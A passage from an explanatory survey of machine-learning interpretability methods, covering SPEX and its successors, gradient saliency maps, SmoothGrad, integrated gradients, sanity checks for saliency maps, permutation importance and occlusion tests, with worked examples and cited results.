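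2. To find out which words a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX reverses a chosen set of words in all 256 masks, hiding the visible ones and showing the hidden ones. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words are in that set.
3. It repeats this with several dozen sets. The resulting signs form a code, which SPEX decodes with an algorithm that engineers designed for correcting errors in digital messages.
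4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks for others that they had obscured. Three different families of masks make it more likely that each large coefficient will be alone in a group at least once.

The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by how well each method predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks, where an $R^2$ of 1 is perfect. These are their results for film reviews:

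| Words in the review | Runs | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 21,504 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 64–127 | about 30,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | about 37,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

SPEX was more accurate at every length, but its accuracy fell as the reviews got longer. Its advantage was smaller on some other tasks, such as questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, where its $R^2$ was 0.48 and LIME's was 0.43.

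*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of one group of words that SPEX found. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX traced the error to a joint effect of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words almost eliminated the error.

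SPEX would be wasteful for 12 inputs, because its standard settings require 21,504 runs and there are only 4,096 subsets. For 784 inputs it would need 39,168 runs, far fewer than the number of pairs of inputs. For all 150,528 values of the colour image it would need about 70,000, fewer even than changing each value up and down would take. But with three families of 256 groups, SPEX can recover at most a few hundred coefficients, so if a network uses a little information from each of thousands of pixels, most of it will be lost. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many coefficients matter. They didn't try it on individual pixels, but on a single photograph divided into 48 cells, where they found that the cells showing a dog and a basketball contributed more together than separately.

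In their next paper, *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a group of words had a large joint effect, smaller groups within it usually did too. They added this pattern as an assumption to reduce the number of runs. They hide random parts of the input, train a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and read the interactions from the trees. This matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. One test combined image patches and caption words, with 60 to 85 inputs and about 700 to 4,400 runs per example.

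The extra assumption can fail, as it does for the XOR problem, which has no smaller effects to guide a decision tree. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees did worse on interactions of this kind. If the trees imitate the network badly, the interactions found describe the trees rather than the network.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) try to correct this with a successor, ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, it trains trees to imitate the model, but it then uses the differences between the trees' outputs and the model's to adjust the estimated interactions. Across 54 datasets, including images, they report lower errors than ProxySPEX with both small and large numbers of runs. ProxySHAP can also extract interactions from deep trees much faster.

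The correction brings back the problem of counting, however. For interactions among up to $k$ of $n$ inputs, Thies and colleagues show that the variance of the correction can grow in proportion to

$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

With too few runs, the correction adds more error than it removes. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, and for larger problems only when the number of runs is much greater than $n^{k-1}$. That means far more than 14,641 runs per image for groups of three cells in an 11 by 11 grid, and far more than 614,656 for groups of three pixels in a 28 by 28 image.

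## Why do pixel sensitivities explain so little about an image classification?

Backpropagation calculates the sensitivity to every pixel of a photograph in a fraction of a second, but those sensitivities are hard to interpret. An income of $30,000 means the same thing on every loan application, whereas pixel 400 may show a cat's ear in one photograph and a sofa in the next. Even a slight camera movement shifts the whole cat onto other pixels. Averaging a pixel's sensitivity over many photographs therefore combines sensitivities to unrelated things, unless the images are aligned, as Rowley's faces and the brain scans were.

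Even in a single photograph, a pixel means little without its neighbours. Suppose a network detects an edge between two adjacent pixels by calculating

$$f(x_1,x_2)=|x_1-x_2|$$

The brighter pixel has a sensitivity of 1 and the darker one has a sensitivity of −1, so the signs swap if the darker pixel becomes the brighter one. Brightening both pixels equally doesn't change the output, even though neither sensitivity is zero.

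*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect with a ball. A network that recognises balls may have negative gradients for a dark ball on a bright background and positive ones for a white ball on a dark background. The researchers found that maps of ordinary photographs looked clearer without the signs of the gradients, but that the signs were useful for handwritten digits that are always white.

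Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar brightness, so a network can spread its weight over many of them and leave each with a small score, as with the brain scans.

### Many small effects that add up

A linear score shows how misleading small sensitivities can be. Take a 28 by 28 image whose 784 pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the score be

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{784}w_ix_i$$

where every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Now change pixels by 0.1, a tenth of their range:

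| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.002 |
| Every pixel, each up or down at random | about 0.056 |
| Every pixel, each in the direction of its weight's sign | 1.57 |

The random changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $0.002\times\sqrt{784}=0.056$. When the signs of the changes match those of the weights, nothing cancels and the sum is $784\times0.002=1.568$. If the original score is −0.5 and feeds a sigmoid, the output starts at 0.38. Random changes typically move it by about 0.01, but the matched changes raise it to 0.74, which reverses a yes-or-no decision.

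The matched effect is $\sqrt d$ times the typical random one, a factor of 3.5 for a dozen inputs, 28 for this image and 388 for the colour image of 150,528 values. Someone who tested one pixel at a time, or added random noise, would conclude that changes of 0.1 hardly matter. The signs of the gradient show which way to change each pixel to get the matched effect, because they are the signs of the weights. But a saliency map that shows only the size of each sensitivity would be a uniform grey square, because all 784 sizes are equal.

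Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. If each pixel can move by at most $\varepsilon$ and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score can move by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, d$$

The limit on each pixel stays the same as the image gets larger, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. To attack networks that aren't linear, they proposed the fast gradient sign method. It calculates the gradient of the training error $J$ with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the error:

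$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J\bigr)$$

They tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much. In one example with GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on photographs, changing each value by 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the classification.

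A map of a model's weights can be hard to interpret even when it describes an accurate model exactly. The logistic regression has no hidden units, so its weights describe it completely, and it classified 98.4% of the unaltered digits correctly. Yet when Goodfellow and his co-authors drew the signs of the weights as a picture, they found that a person couldn't readily see how the picture related to 3s and 7s.

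Training affects how easy a network's weights are to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger maxout network partly on adversarial examples. Its weights became more localised and easier to interpret, and its error rate on new adversarial examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary maxout network. Training with random noise instead left the error rate at 86.2%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

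*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the general condition for a linear classifier. Small adversarial changes are possible when $|w^\top x|$ is much smaller than the length of the weight vector, because the distance from an image to the decision border is

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|}$$

In the example, the weight vector has length 0.56 and the score is −0.5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.89. A change of that length, spread evenly over 784 pixels, alters each pixel by only 0.03.

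Researchers have disputed whether linearity also explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports additional evidence for the linear account but notes that some linear classifiers aren't vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account more directly. Many deep networks are made of linear pieces, and the paper calculated exactly where a network switches from one piece to another along a line. Under the linear account, a photograph and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They didn't, and the network changed pieces more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

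This result means that the sensitivities at the original photograph may no longer apply after a change too small to see. It doesn't affect the arithmetic for a linear score, and the gradient sign method still fools deep networks.

### What would change the score and what produced it

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the derivative to a deep network that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They began with a linear score, where the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular image $x$ it is approximately so:

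$$f(x')\approx f(x)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x'_i-x_i)$$

The derivatives therefore take the place of the weights. For a colour photograph, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute derivatives at each pixel. They averaged the maps from ten cropped and reflected versions of the photograph.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects. They treated the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. A standard program then divided the image by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for the network's five most likely classes.

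The error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on examples with boxes, while Simonyan and colleagues had used only the names of the objects. Their entry the year before had trained on boxes and still had an error rate of 50.0%.

Some of the 46.4% must come from the network failing to recognise the object. On another set of photographs, the correct class was missing from its top five 17.7% of the time. If the rate was similar in the competition, about two thirds of the objects it recognised got a good enough box. The derivatives clearly contained information about where objects were, but the colour program also helped, since it could extend a few highlighted pixels to a whole object. Finding an object also doesn't explain why the network recognised it.

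In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, derivatives don't explain a classification. If a network recognises a car, the derivatives show which changes would make the image more or less like a car, but not what in the image counted as evidence for one. Montavon, Samek and Müller repeated the argument in a 2017 tutorial.

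The linear score makes the difference plain. Its sensitivities are its weights, so its sensitivity map is the same for a 3, a 7 and a blank image. A map that never changes can't explain why two images received different scores. The products $w_ix_i$ do differ between images, and they add up to the score. The squares of the sensitivities add up to something else:

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2=\|\nabla f\|^2$$

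This is the squared steepness of the function at that point, which saturation can make small even for a confident classification.

### Deleting the highlighted regions

Samek and colleagues then compared the derivative with two other ways of making a map. One was deconvolution, which sends a signal back through the network but discards negative values on the way. The other was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Gotsopoulos and colleagues later tried on brain scans. In its simplest form, LRP divides each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

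$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{\sum_m z_mw_{mj}}R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$. If a unit receives 6 from one input and 4 from another, 60% of its relevance goes to the first and 40% to the second. Repeating this down to the pixels gives scores that add up to the network's output.

To compare the maps, they divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by each map. They replaced the highest-ranked square with random values, then the next, and continued until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the total number, the score for a map is

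$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr)$$

A good map ranks the important squares first, so the output falls quickly and the score is high. The random replacements were repeated ten times, and the results were averaged over 5,040 images from each of three collections.

LRP did best on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then the derivative. On SUN397, the derivative did worse than ranking the squares at random. On MIT Places, with the same network, it did better than random, at least for the first replacements. Samek and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the network was trained on MIT Places, and that training hadn't properly determined the derivatives for the SUN397 images, which were less like its training data.

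Several of the researchers had also developed LRP, though they used its existing settings without tuning them for this test. More seriously, the test favours methods with a different purpose. It replaces a region with random values, and the linear example shows how little a random change may do compared with a change in the direction of the gradient. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that derivatives describe movement in one very particular direction, while their test looks for regions where almost any change would harm the prediction. The poor result therefore shows that derivatives are a bad guide to which regions to delete, but not that they were calculated incorrectly.

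They also compared the maps' file sizes, because a noisy image compresses badly. LRP's files were the smallest and the derivative's were the largest. This confirms that the derivative's maps are noisier, but a less noisy map isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, a map that always highlighted the centre of the image would compress very well.

### Why gradients become noisy with depth

Deep networks mostly use rectifiers instead of sigmoids. A rectifier passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A tiny change in the image can flip the sign of some rectifiers' inputs, which makes the gradient jump.

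Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in untrained networks with a single input and 200 rectifiers in each layer. They calculated the slope at 256 evenly spaced values of the input. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which one value doesn't help predict the next.

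The reason is that the gradient is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if every rectifier on the path is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that half the rectifiers in each layer are on for any given input, and that a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. Of the paths that are open for the first input, a share of one half per layer is then also open for the second. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

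$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^L$$

This is 25% for two layers, 0.1% for ten and practically zero for 24.

Two nearly identical photographs should share far more open paths than two typical ones. If a fraction $q$ of the rectifiers active for one photograph are also active for the other in each layer, the same argument gives a correlation of $q^L$ between their gradients. After 50 layers, the correlation is 61% with $q=0.99$ but only 0.5% with $q=0.9$. In a deep network, small differences in each layer can therefore make the two gradients almost uncorrelated.

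Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduce the problem by providing shorter paths. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a typical correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer network with skip connections and suitable rescaling. They also compared the gradients of image networks for 256 small photographs. The structure disappeared with depth in ordinary networks but was still visible after 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

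Their analysis applies to untrained networks, and they expect the effect to weaken during training. It also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas the speckles in a saliency map are differences between pixels of the same image. So the analysis suggests that shattered gradients could cause noisy maps, but doesn't prove it. Shattered gradients also can't fully explain why the maps are unhelpful, since the plain gradient did poorly in Fel and colleagues' pointing game even though the network had skip connections.

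Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel's derivatives in a trained network as they gradually added noise to a photograph, always too little for people to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for red, green and blue changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

### Averaging over noisy copies

If the derivatives fluctuate over invisible distances, an average over nearby images may be more informative than the value at one image. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image several times, calculates the gradient of each copy and averages the results:

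$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\eta_r),\qquad \eta_r\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

They generally got good results when the noise's standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the pixels' range, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. If the fluctuations are independent across copies, averaging 50 copies reduces them by a factor of about seven. At Fel and colleagues' speed for a single gradient, 50 copies would take about 1.5 seconds per image.

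Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient. SmoothGrad's maps also separated the objects better in images with two, such as a cat and a dog. The researchers made these judgments by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. They admit that the speckles in the plain gradient's maps might be faithful, if the network relies on scattered pixels, and that adding noise might sharpen the maps for some other reason.

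The average has an exact meaning, which helps to show what SmoothGrad can and can't do. As the number of copies grows, it approaches

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla f(x+\eta)\bigr]=\nabla_x\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+\eta)\bigr]$$

SmoothGrad computes the gradient of the network's average output for noisy versions of the image. This gradient depends less on tiny fluctuations, but it is still a sensitivity. The linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns the same uninformative grey square as the plain gradient.

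The noise also takes some pixels outside their possible range. A black pixel becomes darker than black in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these impossible values add noise to the map, and estimates the proportion at up to 12.62%. But this estimate comes from the probability that a noisy pixel leaves its range, so it doesn't measure how wrong the resulting map is.

### Adding up the slopes along a path

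Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), answers the objection that a gradient doesn't account for the output. It starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, for which the output is ideally close to zero. It then moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$ and averages the slope for each pixel along the way. The pixel's score is this average multiplied by its total change:

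$$A_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, one calculates the gradient at a series of steps between the two images and takes the average. The scores satisfy a condition called completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

For the earlier function $\sigma(10x_1+2x_2-5)$, the output rises by 0.992 from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 0.827 of this rise to $x_1$ and 0.165 to $x_2$. Their sensitivities at (1, 1) are only 0.009 and 0.002 because the output is saturated there. For the linear score, integrated gradients gives $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, so different images now get different maps.

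*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes two of the conditions behind the method. If the image and the baseline differ in only one input and produce different outputs, that input must get a nonzero score. Two networks that give the same output for every input must also get the same scores, whatever their weights. The plain gradient of a smooth function meets the second condition but can fail the first when the function saturates.

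However, the map depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel has $x_i-x'_i=0$ and therefore scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out the same problem with methods that multiply the gradient by the image, which can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises the ball correctly. With a white baseline, the ball could get a nonzero score, but the white background would score zero.

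Completeness also leaves a lot undetermined. Consider two functions of one pixel, with a baseline of 0:

$$f(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

At $x=1$, $f$ and $g$ both output 1, so the pixel gets a score of 1 in both cases. But brightening the pixel slightly would raise $f$, which has a slope of 1, and lower $g$, which has a slope of −1. With two pixels, $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both give each pixel a score of ½ at (1, 1). Setting one pixel back to 0 would reduce the first output to 0 but only halve the second.

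In 2024, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved impossibility theorems about this kind of ambiguity. For flexible enough models, including neural networks, methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. A method is linear if adding two models together also adds their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorems don't cover them. By definition, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in one pixel.

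### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A sensitivity map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. An edge detector, for example, outlines a cat but cannot classify it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem.

The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. One version starts with the layer nearest the output and continues layer by layer until the whole network is random, while another randomises only one layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. For a linear score, new weights give a new gradient map. The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

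Plain gradients passed the test of whether a method responds to the network's weights and training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Smilkov and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation, which discards negative values in the backward calculation, produced the sharpest maps, so sharpness was a poor reason to trust a map.

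*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods, and every method that left the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, randomizing just the last layer brought the rank correlation with the original map close to zero. The paper suggests that random weights may also make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Some of the change in a map may therefore come from this noise rather than from the loss of what the network had learned.

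The failures are open to question too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. If each image contains a single object, a map from a random network may highlight that object simply because nothing else is there. The paper's experiments used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and their maps differed clearly from those of a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

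Passing the weight randomisation test is weak evidence that a method's maps are correct, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless random pattern would also pass. Researchers sometimes treat it as stronger evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of HiT, a new image classifier, and found little similarity between its maps before and after. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

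### Lesions in known places

A stricter test needs images in which the researchers decide what separates the classes. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) made 60,000 such images, each 140 by 192 pixels, for *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*. Half the experiment used slices of real brain scans as backgrounds, and the other half used artificial cloudy patterns in the shape of a brain. Images in one class had two small round "lesions" in the upper half, and images in the other had none. On average, the networks correctly classified 94% of the brain images and 98% of the cloudy ones.

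They then made maps for 200 images with lesions and measured how well the highest-scoring pixels matched the lesions. The plain gradient did relatively well with both backgrounds. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. The simplest form of LRP did well on the brain scans but less well on the cloudy patterns.

The gradient did well here but came last in Samek and colleagues' test. The tasks were very different, since a lesion is small and local, while a scene such as a kitchen has evidence almost everywhere. The scores here covered only images with lesions, so they didn't measure one of the gradient's faults. On images without lesions, mostly brain scans, it marked lesions that didn't exist. A doctor looking at such a map might search for a disease that the network had correctly ruled out.

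Even in these images, the lesions may not be the only pixels that matter to the network. The lesions changed the brightness of whatever was underneath, so a network might have to compare a spot with its surroundings to recognise a lesion. The surrounding pixels would then matter although they contain no lesion, like the noise-only voxel in Haufe and colleagues' example. A map that highlighted them would score lower, even though it correctly showed pixels the network used.

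## Can a network's answers to altered images be trusted?

A small change to an input keeps it realistic but may not affect the network's output, either because the output is saturated or because the change is too small to cross a threshold. A large change can cross the threshold, but it may also create an off-distribution input, which is unlike anything in the training data. The network will still produce an output, since it can process any set of numbers, but it wasn't trained to produce sensible outputs for such inputs.

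### Two inputs that are almost always equal

The problem can arise with only two inputs. Suppose that $x_1$ follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus a little noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correct answer is $x_1$, and a network has learned

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)^2$$

On real examples the second term is tiny, so training barely constrains $c$. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces each example's $x_2$ with one from a different example. The two inputs then typically differ by about 1.4 instead of 0.05, so the second term can become large.

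| $c$ | Average squared error, real examples | After shuffling $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.000005 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 12 |

The three networks are almost equally accurate on real examples, yet the permutation importance of $x_2$ ranges from 0 to 12. For comparison, shuffling $x_1$ in the first network, which uses only $x_1$, gives a score of 2. The score for $x_2$ depends entirely on how each network extrapolates to pairs of values that never occur.

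*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They measured the effect on data from a known formula with ten inputs. Inputs 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, input 6 had no effect, and inputs 7 to 10 had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests and networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 examples, then ranked the inputs by shuffling. Both kinds of model ranked the inputs correctly when the inputs were independent. When inputs 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, both ranked them above inputs 3, 4 and 5, which had the same coefficient, and often above input 9, which had a larger one. With weaker correlations, more training data removed the error.

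A linear regression kept the inputs in the correct order throughout. Hooker and Mentch prove that shuffling gives each input of such a model an expected score proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance, however correlated the inputs are. Shuffling therefore misleads when the inputs are correlated and the model is also flexible enough to behave unpredictably away from the data.

Hooker and Mentch showed this unpredictability in a simpler experiment. They trained 100 networks on data with two strongly correlated inputs, of which only the first affected the answer. The networks disagreed much more at the shuffled points, which were far from the data, than at points near the data. This variation can raise the score of an input that has no effect on the correct answer.

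### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to replace an input only with values that are plausible given the other inputs. Another is to delete or shuffle the input and train a new model. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, all these methods ranked the inputs in about the same order. But each needs a second model, either to predict the answer or to generate plausible values. The published version, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, includes the warning "there is no free variable importance" in its full title.

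These methods also change what is measured, because an input scores lower when the others contain the same information. For a linear model, replacing an input with a plausible value gives a score proportional to the variance that remains in that input once the others are known. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of each one's variance remains, so each gets about a fifth of the score of an uncorrelated input with the same coefficient. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it, but quite unimportant when they trained a new random forest after shuffling. Other weather variables probably contained much of the same information.

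Response curves have the same problem, because partial dependence combines every value of one input with every real example. Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects as an alternative in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*.

1. Divide the range of incomes into intervals that contain equal numbers of people.
2. Run the model twice for each person, with their income at the lower and then the upper edge of its interval, and take the difference. Leave their other details unchanged.
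3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages, starting from the lowest interval.

If $z_0,z_1,\dots$ are the edges of the intervals and interval $k$ contains $n_k$ people, the curve for input $i$ is

$$\hat f_i(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\Bigl[f\bigl(z_k,x_C^{(n)}\bigr)-f\bigl(z_{k-1},x_C^{(n)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $k(x)$ is the interval containing $x$ and $x_C^{(n)}$ holds person $n$'s other inputs. A constant then shifts the curve so that it averages zero. Someone who earns $42,000 might move to $40,000 and $45,000, but never to $200,000. Each step is small enough to stay near the data, but together the steps cover the whole range, which largely avoids the dilemma.

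Taking differences also separates the effects of correlated inputs. If $f=x_1+x_2^2$, the $x_2^2$ cancels when the model runs twice with the same $x_2$.

Apley tested the method on this function, using 200 noisy examples in which the two inputs were almost equal. He trained a network with ten hidden units and repeated the experiment 50 times. The accumulated curves were close to the true ones every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks fitted the data about as well as the noise allowed, so these errors could not be detected from their accuracy. The new method also needs less computation, since it takes two runs per example, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points.

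When two inputs interact strongly, neither the partial dependence curve nor the accumulated local effects curve is enough. For $f=x_1x_2$, with normally distributed inputs and a correlation of $\rho$, the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat, while the accumulated local effects curve is $\rho(x_1^2-1)$. Apley considers it unclear which is more meaningful and advises looking at both inputs together.

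Researchers still use the method on named variables. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, applies it to a model that predicts the risk of an event over time, using 20 intervals for each continuous input. The method is much less useful for photographs unless they are aligned.

### Covering an image with a grey square

The usual way to make a large change to an image is to cover part of it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this to find out whether a network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

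1. Place a grey square over one part of the photograph.
2. Run the network and record the probability of the correct class, as well as the class with the highest probability.
3. Move the square and repeat until it has covered every part.
4. Draw a map that shows the result for each position of the square.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". This is good evidence that the network used the face, because the new answer matched something in the picture.

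Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most active group of units in the last convolutional layer. In a photograph of a car, these units responded to the text on the car, but covering a wheel had the greatest effect on the classification. The strongest internal response therefore did not show which part of the image mattered most to the classification.

The experimenter has to choose the size of the square that covers part of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and chose 35 by 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That choice was based on how the maps looked, so it doesn't show which size produces the map that best describes the network. On a 224 by 224 image, the smallest square covers 0.2% of the picture and may leave an ear recognisable, while the largest covers 16% and may hide the whole head.

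A smaller step requires more runs of the network. In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret moves a 32 by 32 square two pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 image, that takes 9,409 runs if the square stays inside the picture.

The investigator also has to choose the patch's colour and shape. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels, and *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) mentions black superpixels. The 2017 work also includes a photograph of an Afghan hound that a network classified as an ice lolly, and recommends further investigation. Unlike the tennis ball, an ice lolly is hard to explain by what remains in a picture of a dog, so in such cases the investigator has to check whether the patch itself affected the answer.

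### When the patch changes the answer

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blacking out parts of an image often skews a network's answers. They divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked some out, and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. This is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and so can't skip the blacked-out regions. When they blacked out a random half of the patches, the network's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles a little.

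The network quickly changed its answers even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, so the order of removal didn't explain the errors. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, most of the network's new answers had little to do with the original one.

They then varied the patches:

| Change to the patches | Result |
|---|---|
| Average colour, one random colour, or random pixels | Much the same bias as with black |
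| Blurring instead of covering | Less bias, but the hidden object often remained recognisable |
| Squares from 14 to 56 pixels wide | Bias at every size, but less with very large squares |
| Superpixels instead of squares | Still a large bias |

Blurring shows the dilemma again. It creates a more natural image partly because it removes less information.

The bias made explanations unreliable too. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours for the hidden patches and compared the patches it ranked highest. For the ResNet, the lists for two different colours agreed little more than random lists would. When they deleted the patches LIME ranked highest, as in the deletion tests described earlier, the network changed its answers about as quickly as when they deleted random patches or patches that mattered to a different network.

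This casts some doubt on deletion scores for other convolutional networks, including those that Fel and colleagues used to compare RISE with their Sobol method. A single grey square is probably less misleading than dozens of scattered patches, since it covers less of the image and creates no grid. But a fall in the correct class's probability still doesn't show whether the network lost useful evidence or reacted to the square itself.

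### Leaving the patch out altogether

Vision transformers allow a different solution. They first convert each image patch into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position. Later layers can process any number of tokens, so an investigator can drop the tokens for the hidden patches without replacing them.

When Jain and colleagues removed parts of an image by dropping their tokens, the transformer usually kept its original answer, even after losing large parts of the image. When the answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanations also passed the deletion test: removing the patches LIME identified as important to this transformer changed its answers faster than removing any others. In photographs containing people, dropping the people's tokens changed the transformer's labels for other objects less than blacking out the people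 changed the ResNet's.

The transformer also did much better than the ResNet when both received black patches, so only part of the improvement came from dropping tokens. An incomplete set of tokens is still unlike the whole images the transformer was trained on, and the evidence that this is acceptable is that the transformer handles it well. Switching to a transformer also doesn't help explain a convolutional network already in use.

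### Training again after the removal

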